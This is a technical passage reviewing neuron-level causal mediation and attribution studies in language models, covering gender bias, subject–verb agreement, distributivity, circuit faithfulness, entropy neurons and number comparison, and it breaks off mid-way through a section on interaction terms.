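In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) combined a gradient-style ranking with an intervention of this kind. To study how Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger of two numbers, they ranked its MLP neurons by attribution score and identified 12 neurons in two layers that seemed to do the comparison. They then patched the model's representation of the two numbers while holding these 12 neurons at their old values. The patch became much less effective at changing the answer, so a substantial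 part of its effect had passed through those neurons.

Patching only the neurons at the top of the list catches false positives but misses false negatives, such as a saturated neuron whose estimated effect is zero. To look for these, an experimenter can also rank the neurons by RelP and patch those on which the two methods disagree, or patch a random sample of low-scoring neurons. If 300 randomly chosen low-scoring neurons all have negligible effects, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-scoring neurons have large effects, though in Llama 3.1 8B, 1% is still more than 4,000 neurons.

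## The first neuron-by-neuron studies: gender bias and grammar

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups measured the indirect effect of every neuron in a language model. Vig and colleagues studied gendered pronouns. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). Ban and colleagues studied distributivity, or whether a statement about two people holds for each of them. All three groups used "neuron" to mean a hidden-state coordinate, whereas more recent studies, such as Arora and colleagues', score MLP neurons. Some of the early findings have held up, but others follow largely from the choice of token position or metric.

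### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues put 169 professions into 17 templates, such as *The … said that* and *The … cried because*, to make 2,873 prompts. They used only professions that GPT-2 reads as a single token. To check the templates, they first filled them with *woman* and *man*. The model preferred the matching pronoun in every template, by factors ranging from 2.5 to 55.

They then replaced each female-stereotyped profession with *man* and each male-stereotyped one with *woman*. In the nurse example, this raised the ratio of *he* to *she* from 0.14 to 13.1, a proportional total effect of 92.6. The total effect averaged 112.3 over the dataset for GPT-2 small and 0.12 for the same model with random weights, so nearly all of the effect comes from training. The logarithm of the total effect also correlated moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession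 is.

Stereotypes account for only part of this effect. If a model had no stereotype about nurses, its ratio after *nurse* would be 1. If its ratio after *man* were still 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1, because *man* is a male word. A coordinate can therefore score highly by carrying the ordinary meaning of *man*. A referee for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, noted in a published review that the paper didn't define bias or connect the effect to it.

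Vig and colleagues then patched each coordinate at the profession word. In all five sizes of GPT-2, the coordinates with the largest effects were in the word embeddings (layer 0) and layer 1, and effects also rose slightly in the middle layers. In GPT-2 small, patching the top 4% of coordinates together had as large an effect as patching all of them, and 57% of that top 4% came from layers 0 and 1.

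They also compared the sum of the effects of patching each coordinate alone with the effect of patching all of them at once. The coordinate counts below include the embeddings as a layer.

| Model | Coordinates | Sum of single effects | Effect of patching all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 5,376 | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 9,984 | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 25,600 | 3.5 | 116.0 |
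| GPT-2 large | 47,360 | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78,400 | 2.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues concluded that gender bias is sparse, meaning that a small part of the network accounts for much of it. They also concluded that neurons act synergistically, amplifying one another's effects.

### How sparse is the effect?

Vig and colleagues point out that patching all the coordinates reproduces the total effect by construction. Every activation at the profession word then has the value it would have for *man*, so no information from *nurse* remains there.

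Patching just the 768 coordinates of layer 0 is also guaranteed to work, because the model receives the profession only through its embedding. It is the same as typing *man* in place of *nurse*. These coordinates make up 7.7% of the 9,984 in GPT-2 small, and the measured 4%, or about 400 coordinates, is roughly half of that. The effect is still concentrated, but much less strikingly than comparing 4% with 100% suggests.

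The 400 coordinates also overlap in the information they carry. When Vig and colleagues plotted the scores by layer, they saw vertical stripes, which meant that coordinates with the same index had similar effects in several successive layers. Because of the residual stream, coordinate 17 in layer 1 is coordinate 17 in layer 0 plus an update. If an experimenter has already patched it in layer 0, patching it again in layer 1 may change little. They also compared the stripes with those that appeared when they randomly shuffled the indices, and found that chance explained fewer of the stripes in the higher layers.

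The remaining 96% of coordinates may also affect the output. Many of them reduced the effect when Vig and colleagues added them to the patched group. Because the ranking puts the coordinates with the largest positive effects first, the top group can match the total effect while the rest have positive and negative effects that largely cancel out. The 4% figure might also change if the model's internal coordinates were rotated in a way that left its outputs identical.

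### What the ratio does to the averages

Much of the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 could come from the metric. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.0473 to the logit difference and don't interact on that scale. Each alone has a proportional effect of $e^{0.0473} - 1 \approx 0.048$, so the single effects sum to 4.8. Together they add 4.73 to the logit difference, which is a proportional effect of $e^{4.73} - 1 \approx 112$. The coordinates in GPT-2 probably interact, but the gap in the table isn't good evidence that they do.

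The ratio also gives some prompts far more influence than others. For GPT-2 small, the paper reports an average total effect of 129.4 for female-stereotyped professions and 15.2 for male-stereotyped ones. For the overall average to be 112.3, about 85% of the prompts must use female-stereotyped professions, and those prompts then account for about 98% of that average. The important coordinates for male-stereotyped professions could be very different without changing the ranking much.

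The labels in this comparison may be swapped. The paper's appendix lists 29 female-stereotyped professions and 130 male-stereotyped ones, so the group with 85% of the weight should be the male one. The results for the other four sizes of GPT-2 imply a similar weight, about 82%. Vig and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger for female-stereotyped professions because these are more strongly stereotyped. If the labels are swapped, the effect is actually larger for male-stereotyped professions, which this explanation doesn't account for.

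They also repeated the analysis with three other metrics, including one based on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The general pattern across layers was similar, but the effects were less concentrated in absolute terms, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Why the early layers scored highest

Some decline in effect with depth is built into the experiment. Vig and colleagues patched activations only at the profession word, but the model predicts the pronoun at the last word of the prompt. Attention has to carry the information from one position to the other, and once it has, changing the activations at the profession word makes no difference. In the last layer, the effect of every coordinate at *nurse* must be exactly zero, because no later attention block can carry a change to the last word. The layer pattern therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 stores its gender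 bias in its first two layers.

The architecture doesn't explain everything, though. When Vig and colleagues replaced the professions with *person* and measured the probability of *they*, the effects in GPT-2 medium were spread much more evenly across the layers, although the position was the same. The conference version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020), reports that only about 30 of the top 100 coordinates for *they* in GPT-2 small came from the embeddings and the first layer. Vig and colleagues take this as a sign that the embeddings contain little information about gender-neutral reference. The comparison isn't clean, because the model may be predicting a plural *they* that refers to other people.

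The concentration in the earliest layers also doesn't fully carry over to other models. Vig and colleagues tested Transformer-XL, XLNet, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and none showed the same sharp drop after the embeddings. The effects mostly declined gradually, but in Transformer-XL they rose over the first third of the layers. The researchers had no compelling explanation for these differences.

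A more recent study of gender bias, *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), found the opposite pattern at a different token position. It used models that answer questions about images, and changed the gender in questions of the form "Is there a male nurse in the photo?" It measured mediation through the hidden state at the last token, which it reduced to one number per layer. The effect was near zero in the shallow layers and largest in the deep ones. This isn't a failed replication of the GPT-2 study, because the models, prompts and units all differ. The two findings are also compatible, since attention has to move information about an earlier word to the last token, so the effect there can peak late even if the effect at the profession word peaks early.

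The ranking of components may also depend on the direction of the patch. Vig and colleagues ranked neurons using only the inserting direction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of attention heads from both directions and found a rank correlation of only 0.603 on the gender-bias task, far lower than on subject–verb agreement. They didn't make this comparison for neurons.

Finally, the sentences were very simple. One NeurIPS referee doubted that the effects would stay concentrated in more complex sentences, where verbs and later clauses also carry gender associations. Vig and colleagues acknowledged that a limited set of templates can't cover all forms of gender bias, and that their results might not generalise beyond English.

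### Subject–verb agreement

Finlayson and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. They switched the subject between singular and plural, and measured the ratio of the originally wrong verb form's probability to the originally right one's. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six constructions.

| Construction | Example | Subject next to verb? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | *The athlete confuses* | yes |
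| Within a relative clause | *The friend that the lawyers like* | yes |
| Across one adverb | *The kids gently admire* | no |
| Across two adverbs | *The father openly and deliberately avoids* | no |
| Across a prepositional phrase | *The mother behind the cars approves* | no |
| Across a relative clause | *The farmer that the parents love confuses* | no |

They tested the five sizes of GPT-2 as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet. When the subject was next to the verb, GPT-2's average total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, far above those for gender bias. The difference is smaller on the logit scale, where a proportional effect of 1,000 to 5,000 on a single prompt is a change of 6.9 to 8.5 in the logit difference, and an effect of 112 is a change of 4.7. Adverbs increased the total effect, and phrases that contained another noun reduced it. Larger models did not consistently have larger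 effects.

For each layer, Finlayson and colleagues averaged the indirect effects of the top 5% of coordinates. In GPT-2, this average kept rising up to the top layers when the subject was next to the verb. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, it peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns. In XLNet, the pattern was similar for every construction, and the effects approached zero in the final layer.

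Larger models had lower peaks and spread the effects over more layers, but the overall shapes stayed the same. With random weights, GPT-2's effects peaked at layer 0 and were close to zero in all the higher layers.

### One agreement mechanism or two?

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. But a model with one mechanism could produce much the same result.

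They don't specify which token position they patched, but they followed Vig and colleagues' approach, so it was probably the subject, the word they had edited. In *The athlete*, the subject is the last word of the prompt, so the model predicts the verb at the patched position. A top-layer coordinate there feeds almost directly into the prediction and can have a large effect. In *The kids gently*, the model predicts the verb at *gently*, so the top-layer coordinates at *kids* can't affect the prediction. One intervening word is enough to cause this change, as in the experiment.

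Other details fit this explanation. XLNet normally makes its prediction at an extra placeholder position after the prompt, so the subject is never in the last position. This may be why XLNet has only one pattern. Finlayson and colleagues also found that the top coordinates for different constructions hardly overlapped in the highest layer. If the true effects there are zero for most constructions, the ranking is arbitrary and the top coordinates should overlap little.

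A follow-up study provides better evidence that the difference is real. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) translated three of the constructions into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They found separate patterns for adjacent and separated subjects in every language, including in BERT-style models. These models predict the verb at a blank in the sentence rather than at the subject. If the patch was again at the subject, top-layer effects must be zero for both adjacent and separated subjects, so the position of the prediction can't explain the two patterns.

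This supports the claim that the model handles the two cases differently somewhere, but it doesn't show that the model has two complete mechanisms. For example, the two cases could share all of their computation except for an attention head that copies information from the previous word, which helps only when the subject is next to the verb.

### Do different sentences use the same neurons?

Finlayson and colleagues also compared the top 5% of coordinates across constructions. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, grammatically similar constructions shared more of their top coordinates. However, the researchers picked this layer because it matched their predicted similarities best, so some of the agreement may be due to chance.

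As a control in their multilingual study, Mueller, Xia and Linzen compared the 30 coordinates with the largest effects for each construction to the top 30 for two tasks that don't involve agreement. One task used common word pairs such as *police officer*, and the other used plausible descriptions such as a *red apple*. In English, the agreement constructions shared many of their top coordinates with one another, but almost none with the other tasks.

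This rules out one explanation for the overlap between constructions, that it comes from residual-stream coordinates which take extreme values on almost any text and so might score highly on any task. Those coordinates should also have appeared in the control tasks.

The control doesn't show that the shared coordinates are specific to agreement. Every agreement prompt changed a noun between singular and plural, and neither control task did. A coordinate that represents grammatical number for many purposes, including the choice between *it* and *they*, would produce the same result. A better control would also change a noun between singular and plural, but measure something other than the verb.

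In XGLM, which predicts the next word as GPT-2 does, the top coordinates overlapped significantly between languages for every construction. In multilingual BERT, however, most comparisons between languages showed no significant overlap, even though the layer patterns were similar.

### Distributivity

Ban and colleagues tested whether models distinguish distributive predicates like *laughed*, which apply to each member of a pair, from ambiguous ones like *pushed a rock*. They gave each model a premise about two people or things and a hypothesis about one of them, and measured the model's odds of judging that the hypothesis didn't follow. They used 164 premise–hypothesis pairs for each kind of predicate.

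The study covered five DeBERTa models and RoBERTa-large, all trained to judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another. The models answered that the hypothesis followed in almost every case. The only exception was RoBERTa-large, whose score of 0.61% on the ambiguous predicates corresponds to one pair out of 164. The effects are therefore changes in the odds of each answer, and these changes were almost never large enough to change the answer itself.

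In DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, the average total effect was 0.856 in log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. This would raise a 1% probability of "doesn't follow" to 2.3%. Ban and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in five of the six models and concluded that these models distinguish the two kinds of predicate to some extent.

Ban and colleagues changed the predicate's type by swapping in a random predicate of the other type, so *smiled* might become *built a house*. This also changes the topic, the sentence length and whether the verb has an object. A model could respond to any of these differences without representing distributivity.

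Ban and colleagues scored each coordinate at all tokens at once, then patched the top 1% in each layer together. The effects were largest in or near the middle layers, which they interpreted as the place where the models encode distributivity. But patching all the coordinates of any one layer at every token reproduces the total effect. The middle-layer peak therefore shows only that the top 1% of coordinates account for more of the effect there, and the other layers may contain just as much of the information.

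The most extreme result came from coordinate 1279 in the lowest layer of DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, which alone had an indirect effect of 0.67, or 79% of the total effect of 0.856. At the lowest layer, the model has combined little information across the words of the sentence, so this coordinate is unlikely to represent whether an action applies to two people jointly or separately. It may respond to something simpler, such as a difference between the words in the two groups of predicates, or it may be one of the coordinates with unusually large values. Swapping one distributive predicate for another of a different length, and patching the same coordinate, would help distinguish these possibilities.

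## MLP neurons in recent models: how few carry a behaviour

The early studies scored hidden-state coordinates, so their findings about how few units carry a behaviour depend on axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary. MLP neurons are better units to count, but large models have so many that researchers did not score them all until several years later.

### Arithmetic in GPT-J

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, considered it impractical to score every neuron in a model with billions of parameters. They patched whole attention and MLP blocks in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and scored individual units in only one layer.

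Their prompts ask questions such as *What is the sum of 25 and 7?* The two prompts in a pair have the same operation but different numbers. Let $r'$ be the correct result for the original prompt and $r$ the correct result for the counterfactual prompt. The indirect effect of a component $z$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right],$$

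where $P$ is the probability in the ordinary run on the original prompt and $P^*$ is the probability after inserting the counterfactual value of $z$. The score is high when the patch makes the counterfactual result more likely and the original result less likely.

At the last token, the MLP blocks with the largest effects were in layers 19 and 20. To test whether these blocks carry the result or just the numbers in the question, Stolfo and colleagues also used pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, the share of all MLP effects (on a logarithmic scale) that came from the later half of the layers at the last token fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, which suggests that the blocks carry the result. The formula probably exaggerates the drop, though. When $r$ and $r'$ are the same number, it simplifies to $(P^*-P)^2/(2PP^*)$, and squaring shrinks small effects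 relative to large ones.

In layer 19, they scored each of the 4,096 entries of the MLP block's output. They call these entries neurons, but the entries come after the down-projection, so each one mixes contributions from all the MLP neurons in the layer. They ranked the entries separately for arithmetic with numerals, arithmetic with number words (*two* instead of *2*), finding a number in the prompt, and recalling a fact, then compared the top 400 for each task. The two arithmetic lists shared half their entries. Each shared 22–23% with the number-finding list and 9–10% with the facts list. Two random lists of 400 would share 9.8% on average.

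As with the agreement coordinates, the overlap with an unrelated task was at chance level, so the rankings probably didn't just pick out entries with extreme values. But a top-400 list has 400 entries for any behaviour, so it can't show how many units arithmetic needs.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) measured how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour. They ranked the units by estimated effect and added them from the top of the ranking until the chosen set, called the circuit, reproduced the behaviour.

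Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit and $\overline{C}$ all the units outside it. To test the circuit alone, the experimenter runs the model with every unit in $\overline{C}$ set to its mean over a dataset. Let $m(C)$ be the average output metric in these runs, $m(\overline{C})$ the average when only the circuit's units are at their means, and $m(\varnothing)$ the average when all units are. Then

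$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the metric is 4.0 in the whole model, 0.5 with every unit ablated and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness scores are good, despite the name. (This is a different property from the completeness of integrated gradients.)

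The OR model from earlier, $m = 2\min(1,\,a+b)+c$, shows why both tests are useful. Suppose all three neurons are at 1 and, for simplicity, ablation sets them to 0. Keeping only the circuit $\{a, c\}$ leaves the metric at 3, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. If we ablate $a$ and $c$ instead, $b$ alone keeps the metric at 2, so completeness is 2/3. The faithfulness test doesn't detect that $b$ can substitute for $a$. In the AND model, $m = 2ab + c$, the same circuit has a perfect completeness of 0, but its faithfulness is only 1/3 because $a$ does nothing without $b$.

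Both scores leave out part of the computation. Ablated neurons keep their average contribution, so the scores measure only the effect of activations that vary from prompt to prompt. When the units are MLP neurons, the attention blocks also keep running in every condition, and subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ removes whatever they contribute without varying input from the MLP blocks. A faithful circuit of 200 neurons therefore still relies on the attention blocks and the other neurons' average contributions to do the task.

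### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence.

| Task | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | *The parents* (*are*) | *The parent* (*is*) |
| Within a relative clause | *The athlete that the managers* (*like*) | *The athlete that the manager* (*likes*) |
| Across a relative clause | *The athlete that the managers like* (*does*) | *The athletes that the managers like* (*do*) |
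| Across a prepositional phrase | *The secretaries near the cars* (*have*) | *The secretary near the cars* (*has*) |

For each task, they ranked the units on 300 prompt pairs and evaluated the circuits on 40 others, using the logit difference as the metric.

They first ranked the units with integrated gradients. Circuits made of MLP neurons, which they call MLP activations, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP-output coordinates, the unit Stolfo and colleagues used for arithmetic. The ratio was similar in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

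The down-projection helps explain the gap. It generally spreads a neuron's output across all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, so keeping that neuron's contribution intact takes thousands of units after the down-projection but only one before it. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity causes the gap, because it gives neurons a privileged basis that MLP outputs lack. They also found that neurons' scores are more spread out than those of MLP outputs, with more extreme values, so a short list of neurons accounts for more of the total.

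Ranking the neurons with RelP, which estimates their effects from a modified gradient, reduced the number further. About 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because one neuron at two token positions counts as two units. For example, in the task with a prepositional phrase, neuron 12056 in layer 19 (L19/N12056) is among the top units at three positions.

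The good completeness score matters as much as the faithfulness score. When those 200 neurons were fixed at their means, the remaining neurons contributed almost nothing to the choice of verb, so on these prompts there is little sign that other neurons can substitute for them, as $b$ does in the OR model.

This result does not show that 200 neurons are enough for agreement in general, because each task had its own circuit and the 40 test pairs followed the same templates as the 300 used for the ranking. Other sentences might need other neurons. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that agreement circuits in GPT-2 small could differ almost completely between groups of templates.

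The neurons also have many connections. When Arora and colleagues removed the weakest connections between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to maintain faithfulness above 80%.

### What the agreement neurons respond to

To see what neurons in a 500-unit circuit for the task with a prepositional phrase do, Arora and colleagues looked at the texts that activate them most. At the subject and the preposition after it, the top neurons are generally in the middle layers and track whether the noun is singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, they are mostly in the final layers and track whether the upcoming verb is singular or plural.

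Some neurons have a clear pattern. L17/N4140, for instance, activates positively on plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder to interpret, such as L30/N11158, the highest-scoring neuron in the circuit, which activates positively on the English word *it* and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Llama's neurons are gated, so their activations can be positive or negative, and Arora and colleagues describe each sign separately.

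These labels come from reading examples that show when each neuron is active, whereas the attribution scores estimate how much it matters for the verb. A neuron may be active for several unrelated reasons.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Because many neurons are polysemantic, researchers often replace them with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activation vector $x$, it computes the feature activations

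$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU and the other symbols are learned weights. Training encourages most entries of $f$ to be zero. The SAE then rebuilds $x$ from the active features, but never perfectly, so part of the original vector is left over as an error term.

Arora and colleagues used SAEs with eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 32,768 features per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features with integrated gradients and about the same size with RelP. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where they report results only with integrated gradients, neurons came close to SAEs.

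The comparison arguably favours the SAEs, because an error term could enter the circuit as its own node even though it can contain anything the features missed. Neurons have no error term and need no extra training. But even when the numbers are equal, an SAE feature might be easier to understand than a neuron like L30/N11158, and faithfulness doesn't measure that.

Arora and colleagues conclude that new methods for learning features should have to beat a neuron-level baseline, which recent work on circuits had left out. They suggest that gated MLPs may let a model store more features without making its neurons less sparse. They don't test this explanation. Doing so would require comparing otherwise similar models with and without gates.

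### Ranking neurons without counterfactual prompts

For many behaviours, there is no obvious way to write matching pairs of prompts. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with the original prompts alone, comparing each neuron's activation with zero. The RelP score becomes

$$n(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial n},$$

with the gradient computed by RelP's rules. Neurons again gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again needed fewer of them than integrated gradients. The same pattern held when they evaluated the circuits by setting neurons to zero instead of to their means.

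This score, like the effect of setting a neuron to zero, can be high for a neuron whose activation is the same on singular and plural subjects, so it doesn't estimate the indirect effect.

Also, only the ranking step works without pairs. The metric still compares two verb forms chosen in advance, and the sentences come from the four templates. The experiment makes it more plausible that the method would work on ordinary text, but doesn't test it there.

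### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues then studied the question *What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?*, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had used learned features to trace how another model answered this question. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would show the same steps.

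They scored each neuron by its contribution to the sum of the model's five highest logits, again without a counterfactual prompt, and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. This metric doesn't compare Austin with another answer, so a neuron can pass the threshold by raising the logits of several likely words. The later steps used both measurement and judgement.

| Step | Outcome | Basis |
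|---|---|---|
| Exclude certain neurons | 12 neurons removed from the circuits | researchers' choice |
| Keep neurons above the threshold | 257 neurons | estimated by RelP |
| Pick neurons with meaningful descriptions | 23 neurons | researchers' choice |
| Sort and name them | 6 groups | researchers' choice |
| Set a steering strength for each group | one value between −4 and 4 | researchers' choice |
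| Run the model with one group steered | top answer changed for 5 of 6 groups | measured |

An automatic system described each neuron by having a language model write 20 candidate descriptions and keeping the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. The six groups are "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). They match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found, a result that Arora and colleagues call striking.

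The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers knew the categories before they picked 23 of the 257 neurons. Some of the labels are also imprecise. According to the descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in *un*. The other 234 neurons also passed the threshold, but the six-step story doesn't cover them.

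The steering results are better evidence. To steer a group, the experimenter multiplies each of its activations by a number $\alpha$, so that 0 switches the group off and a negative value reverses the sign of its activations. For five groups, steering changed the model's top answer to one that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

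Steering at up to four times the normal strength, or with the sign reversed, can push activations well outside their usual range. The researchers also chose a separate strength for each group of neurons. The test would be more convincing with a single strength fixed in advance and with random groups for comparison.

They also steered a single neuron, L23/N8079, on all 50 questions in their dataset. It scored highest in the "say a capital" group, and its description is "the phrase *is* when referring to state capitals". They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 and tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. On most questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from *Austin* to *Texas*.

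This is the clearest single-neuron result in the study. It comes from milder interventions than the group experiment used, and it covers many questions. It also supports the two-step account, since the prompt mentions only Dallas and the model must have inferred the state to name it. It doesn't show that L23/N8079 stores any capitals, because the neuron could favour a capital over a state as the kind of answer while other neurons determine which capital.

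### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons make the model more or less confident without changing its top prediction. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied two kinds in the last layer. The first kind, entropy neurons, had puzzled earlier researchers because their output vectors are unusually long, which suggests that the neurons matter, but point in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing.

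Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Suppose the stream has length 4 and the logit difference between *he* and *she* is −2.0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 3 at a right angle to the stream, in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The stream's length becomes $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$, so normalisation divides by a number 5/4 as large. Every logit difference shrinks to four fifths of its former size. This one becomes −1.6, so *she* is still more likely than *he*, but by a smaller factor.

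To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron to its mean and measured the average absolute change in the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token). They call this the total effect, TE. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor frozen at its original value and called the result the direct effect, DE. The share of the effect that depends on the change in the divisor is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}.$$

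In the example above, the frozen run would show no change, so this share would be 1. In GPT-2 small, they compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the divisor made a large difference for the entropy neurons but no significant difference for the random ones. In some cases, an entropy neuron's direct effect was only a small fraction of its total effect. They also found entropy neurons in models from several other families, including Llama 2 7B.

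Ranking neurons by their AIE on a logit difference can make an entropy neuron look as if it carries a specific behaviour. Suppose an entropy neuron is inactive on *The nurse said that* and active on *The man said that*. Inserting its counterfactual value could move the logit difference from −2.0 to −1.6, an indirect effect of +0.4, and the neuron would seem to carry gender. But the same patch would shrink the difference between any other two words by the same proportion. Making the metric depend on the profession, as Vig and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem, because shrinking a preference for the stereotype always counts as a positive effect. Freezing the divisor would reveal such a neuron, as would measuring a few unrelated word pairs.

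Neurons of the second kind, token frequency neurons, move the model's prediction towards or away from how often each word occurs in general. Their direct effect is the effect that remains when the experimenter holds the logits constant along the word-frequency direction. One such neuron in Pythia-410M brings the prediction closer to the general frequencies by suppressing common words, which suggests that without this neuron the model would predict common words too often.

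A single neuron can have a large effect on confidence. Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. The model becomes very confident during the repetition because it can copy the earlier text. They stopped one entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, from rising above its average activation during the first copy. The entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible words, fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, lowering confidence in this way slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

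### Neurons that follow misleading examples

In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that lead a model to follow false rules in its prompt. One prompt contains the false rule that force equals mass times final speed divided by time, along with three worked examples. It ends with a question about the actual force on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, but the false rule gives 24.

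They took one prompt for each of 695 false theories and paired it with a version without the worked examples. Using 486 of the theories, they searched layers 24 to 35 of Qwen3-4B Base for MLP neurons whose activation rose when the examples were present and whose output favoured the false answer. On the other 209 theories, they ran the full prompt but replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the version without examples. As controls, they did the same with five random sets of neurons from the same layers whose activations responded about as strongly to the examples.

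| Neurons patched | Shift towards the true answer, in logits | Range across random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.024 | −0.005 to +0.006 |
| 20 | +0.047 | +0.001 to +0.012 |
| 50 | +0.069 | −0.020 to +0.011 |

The test theories played no part in selecting the neurons, and the random neurons came from the same layers, so the design avoids two common mistakes. All three shifts lie outside the range of the random sets, but they are tiny. Even the largest multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by only about 1.07. The shifts are also uncertain, since the one for 20 neurons has a standard error of about 0.035 and is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The controls make it unlikely that patching 20 random neurons from those layers would do the same, but they don't show that the average shift over new theories would be positive.

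The top-ranked neuron, L34/N1057, scored 1.03 for direct contribution to the false answer, more than ten times the score of the next two neurons. Yet patching it together with four others moved the logits by only 0.024. The score isn't in units of logits because it leaves out the final normalisation. The neuron's activation also changed in the same direction on only 60% of the theories.

Li and colleagues say the result is consistent with a "partially concentrated" late-layer pathway, but don't claim that these neurons alone encode learning from examples. They note that removing the examples also changes the prompt's length and format, which could affect the neurons.

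### Twelve neurons that compare two numbers

The evidence is stronger for the 12 comparison neurons that Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B using attribution patching. The model's task is to give the larger of two two-digit numbers. To check what patching changes, they first patched the representation of the pair 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10. The model answered 3, not 60, so the patch had carried over the position of the larger number, not its value.

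Of the 37,888 neurons in layers 14 and 15, twelve ranked in the top 20 both for changes to the first number and for changes to the second, measured on 128 examples. Six were in each layer. Two random top-20 lists would almost never share even one neuron. Keeping only the neurons on both lists also excludes those that respond to a change in only one of the numbers.

They tested the 12 neurons on 400 other examples, with randomly chosen neurons as a control. In this experiment, described earlier, holding the 12 neurons at their old values weakened the patch.

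Their activations also suggest how the comparison works. Hindupur and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation over a grid of number pairs. In layer 14, some neurons indicate that the numbers lie in a certain range, and others compare the two numbers within a limited range. Certain neurons in layer 15 combine these signals to compare the numbers across the whole range. Their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative when it is smaller.

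The evidence covers one model and one type of question, and the two numbers always had different first digits in the patching experiments. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs the components they identified, since it might still find the larger number in another way if those components were removed.

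## Interactions between components and compensation after ablation

Patching one neuron at a time shows how much that neuron matters while the rest of the model is intact. It doesn't show what happens when several neurons change together, or whether another part of the model compensates when one stops working. In either case, an important neuron can rank near the bottom.

### The interaction term

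When a neuron supports a behaviour, inserting its counterfactual activation lowers the metric and restoring its original activation raises it. Write the drop and the gain as

$$D(n) = m(x) - m(x;\,n\leftarrow n(x')), \qquad G(n) = m(x';\,n\leftarrow n(x)) - m(x').$$

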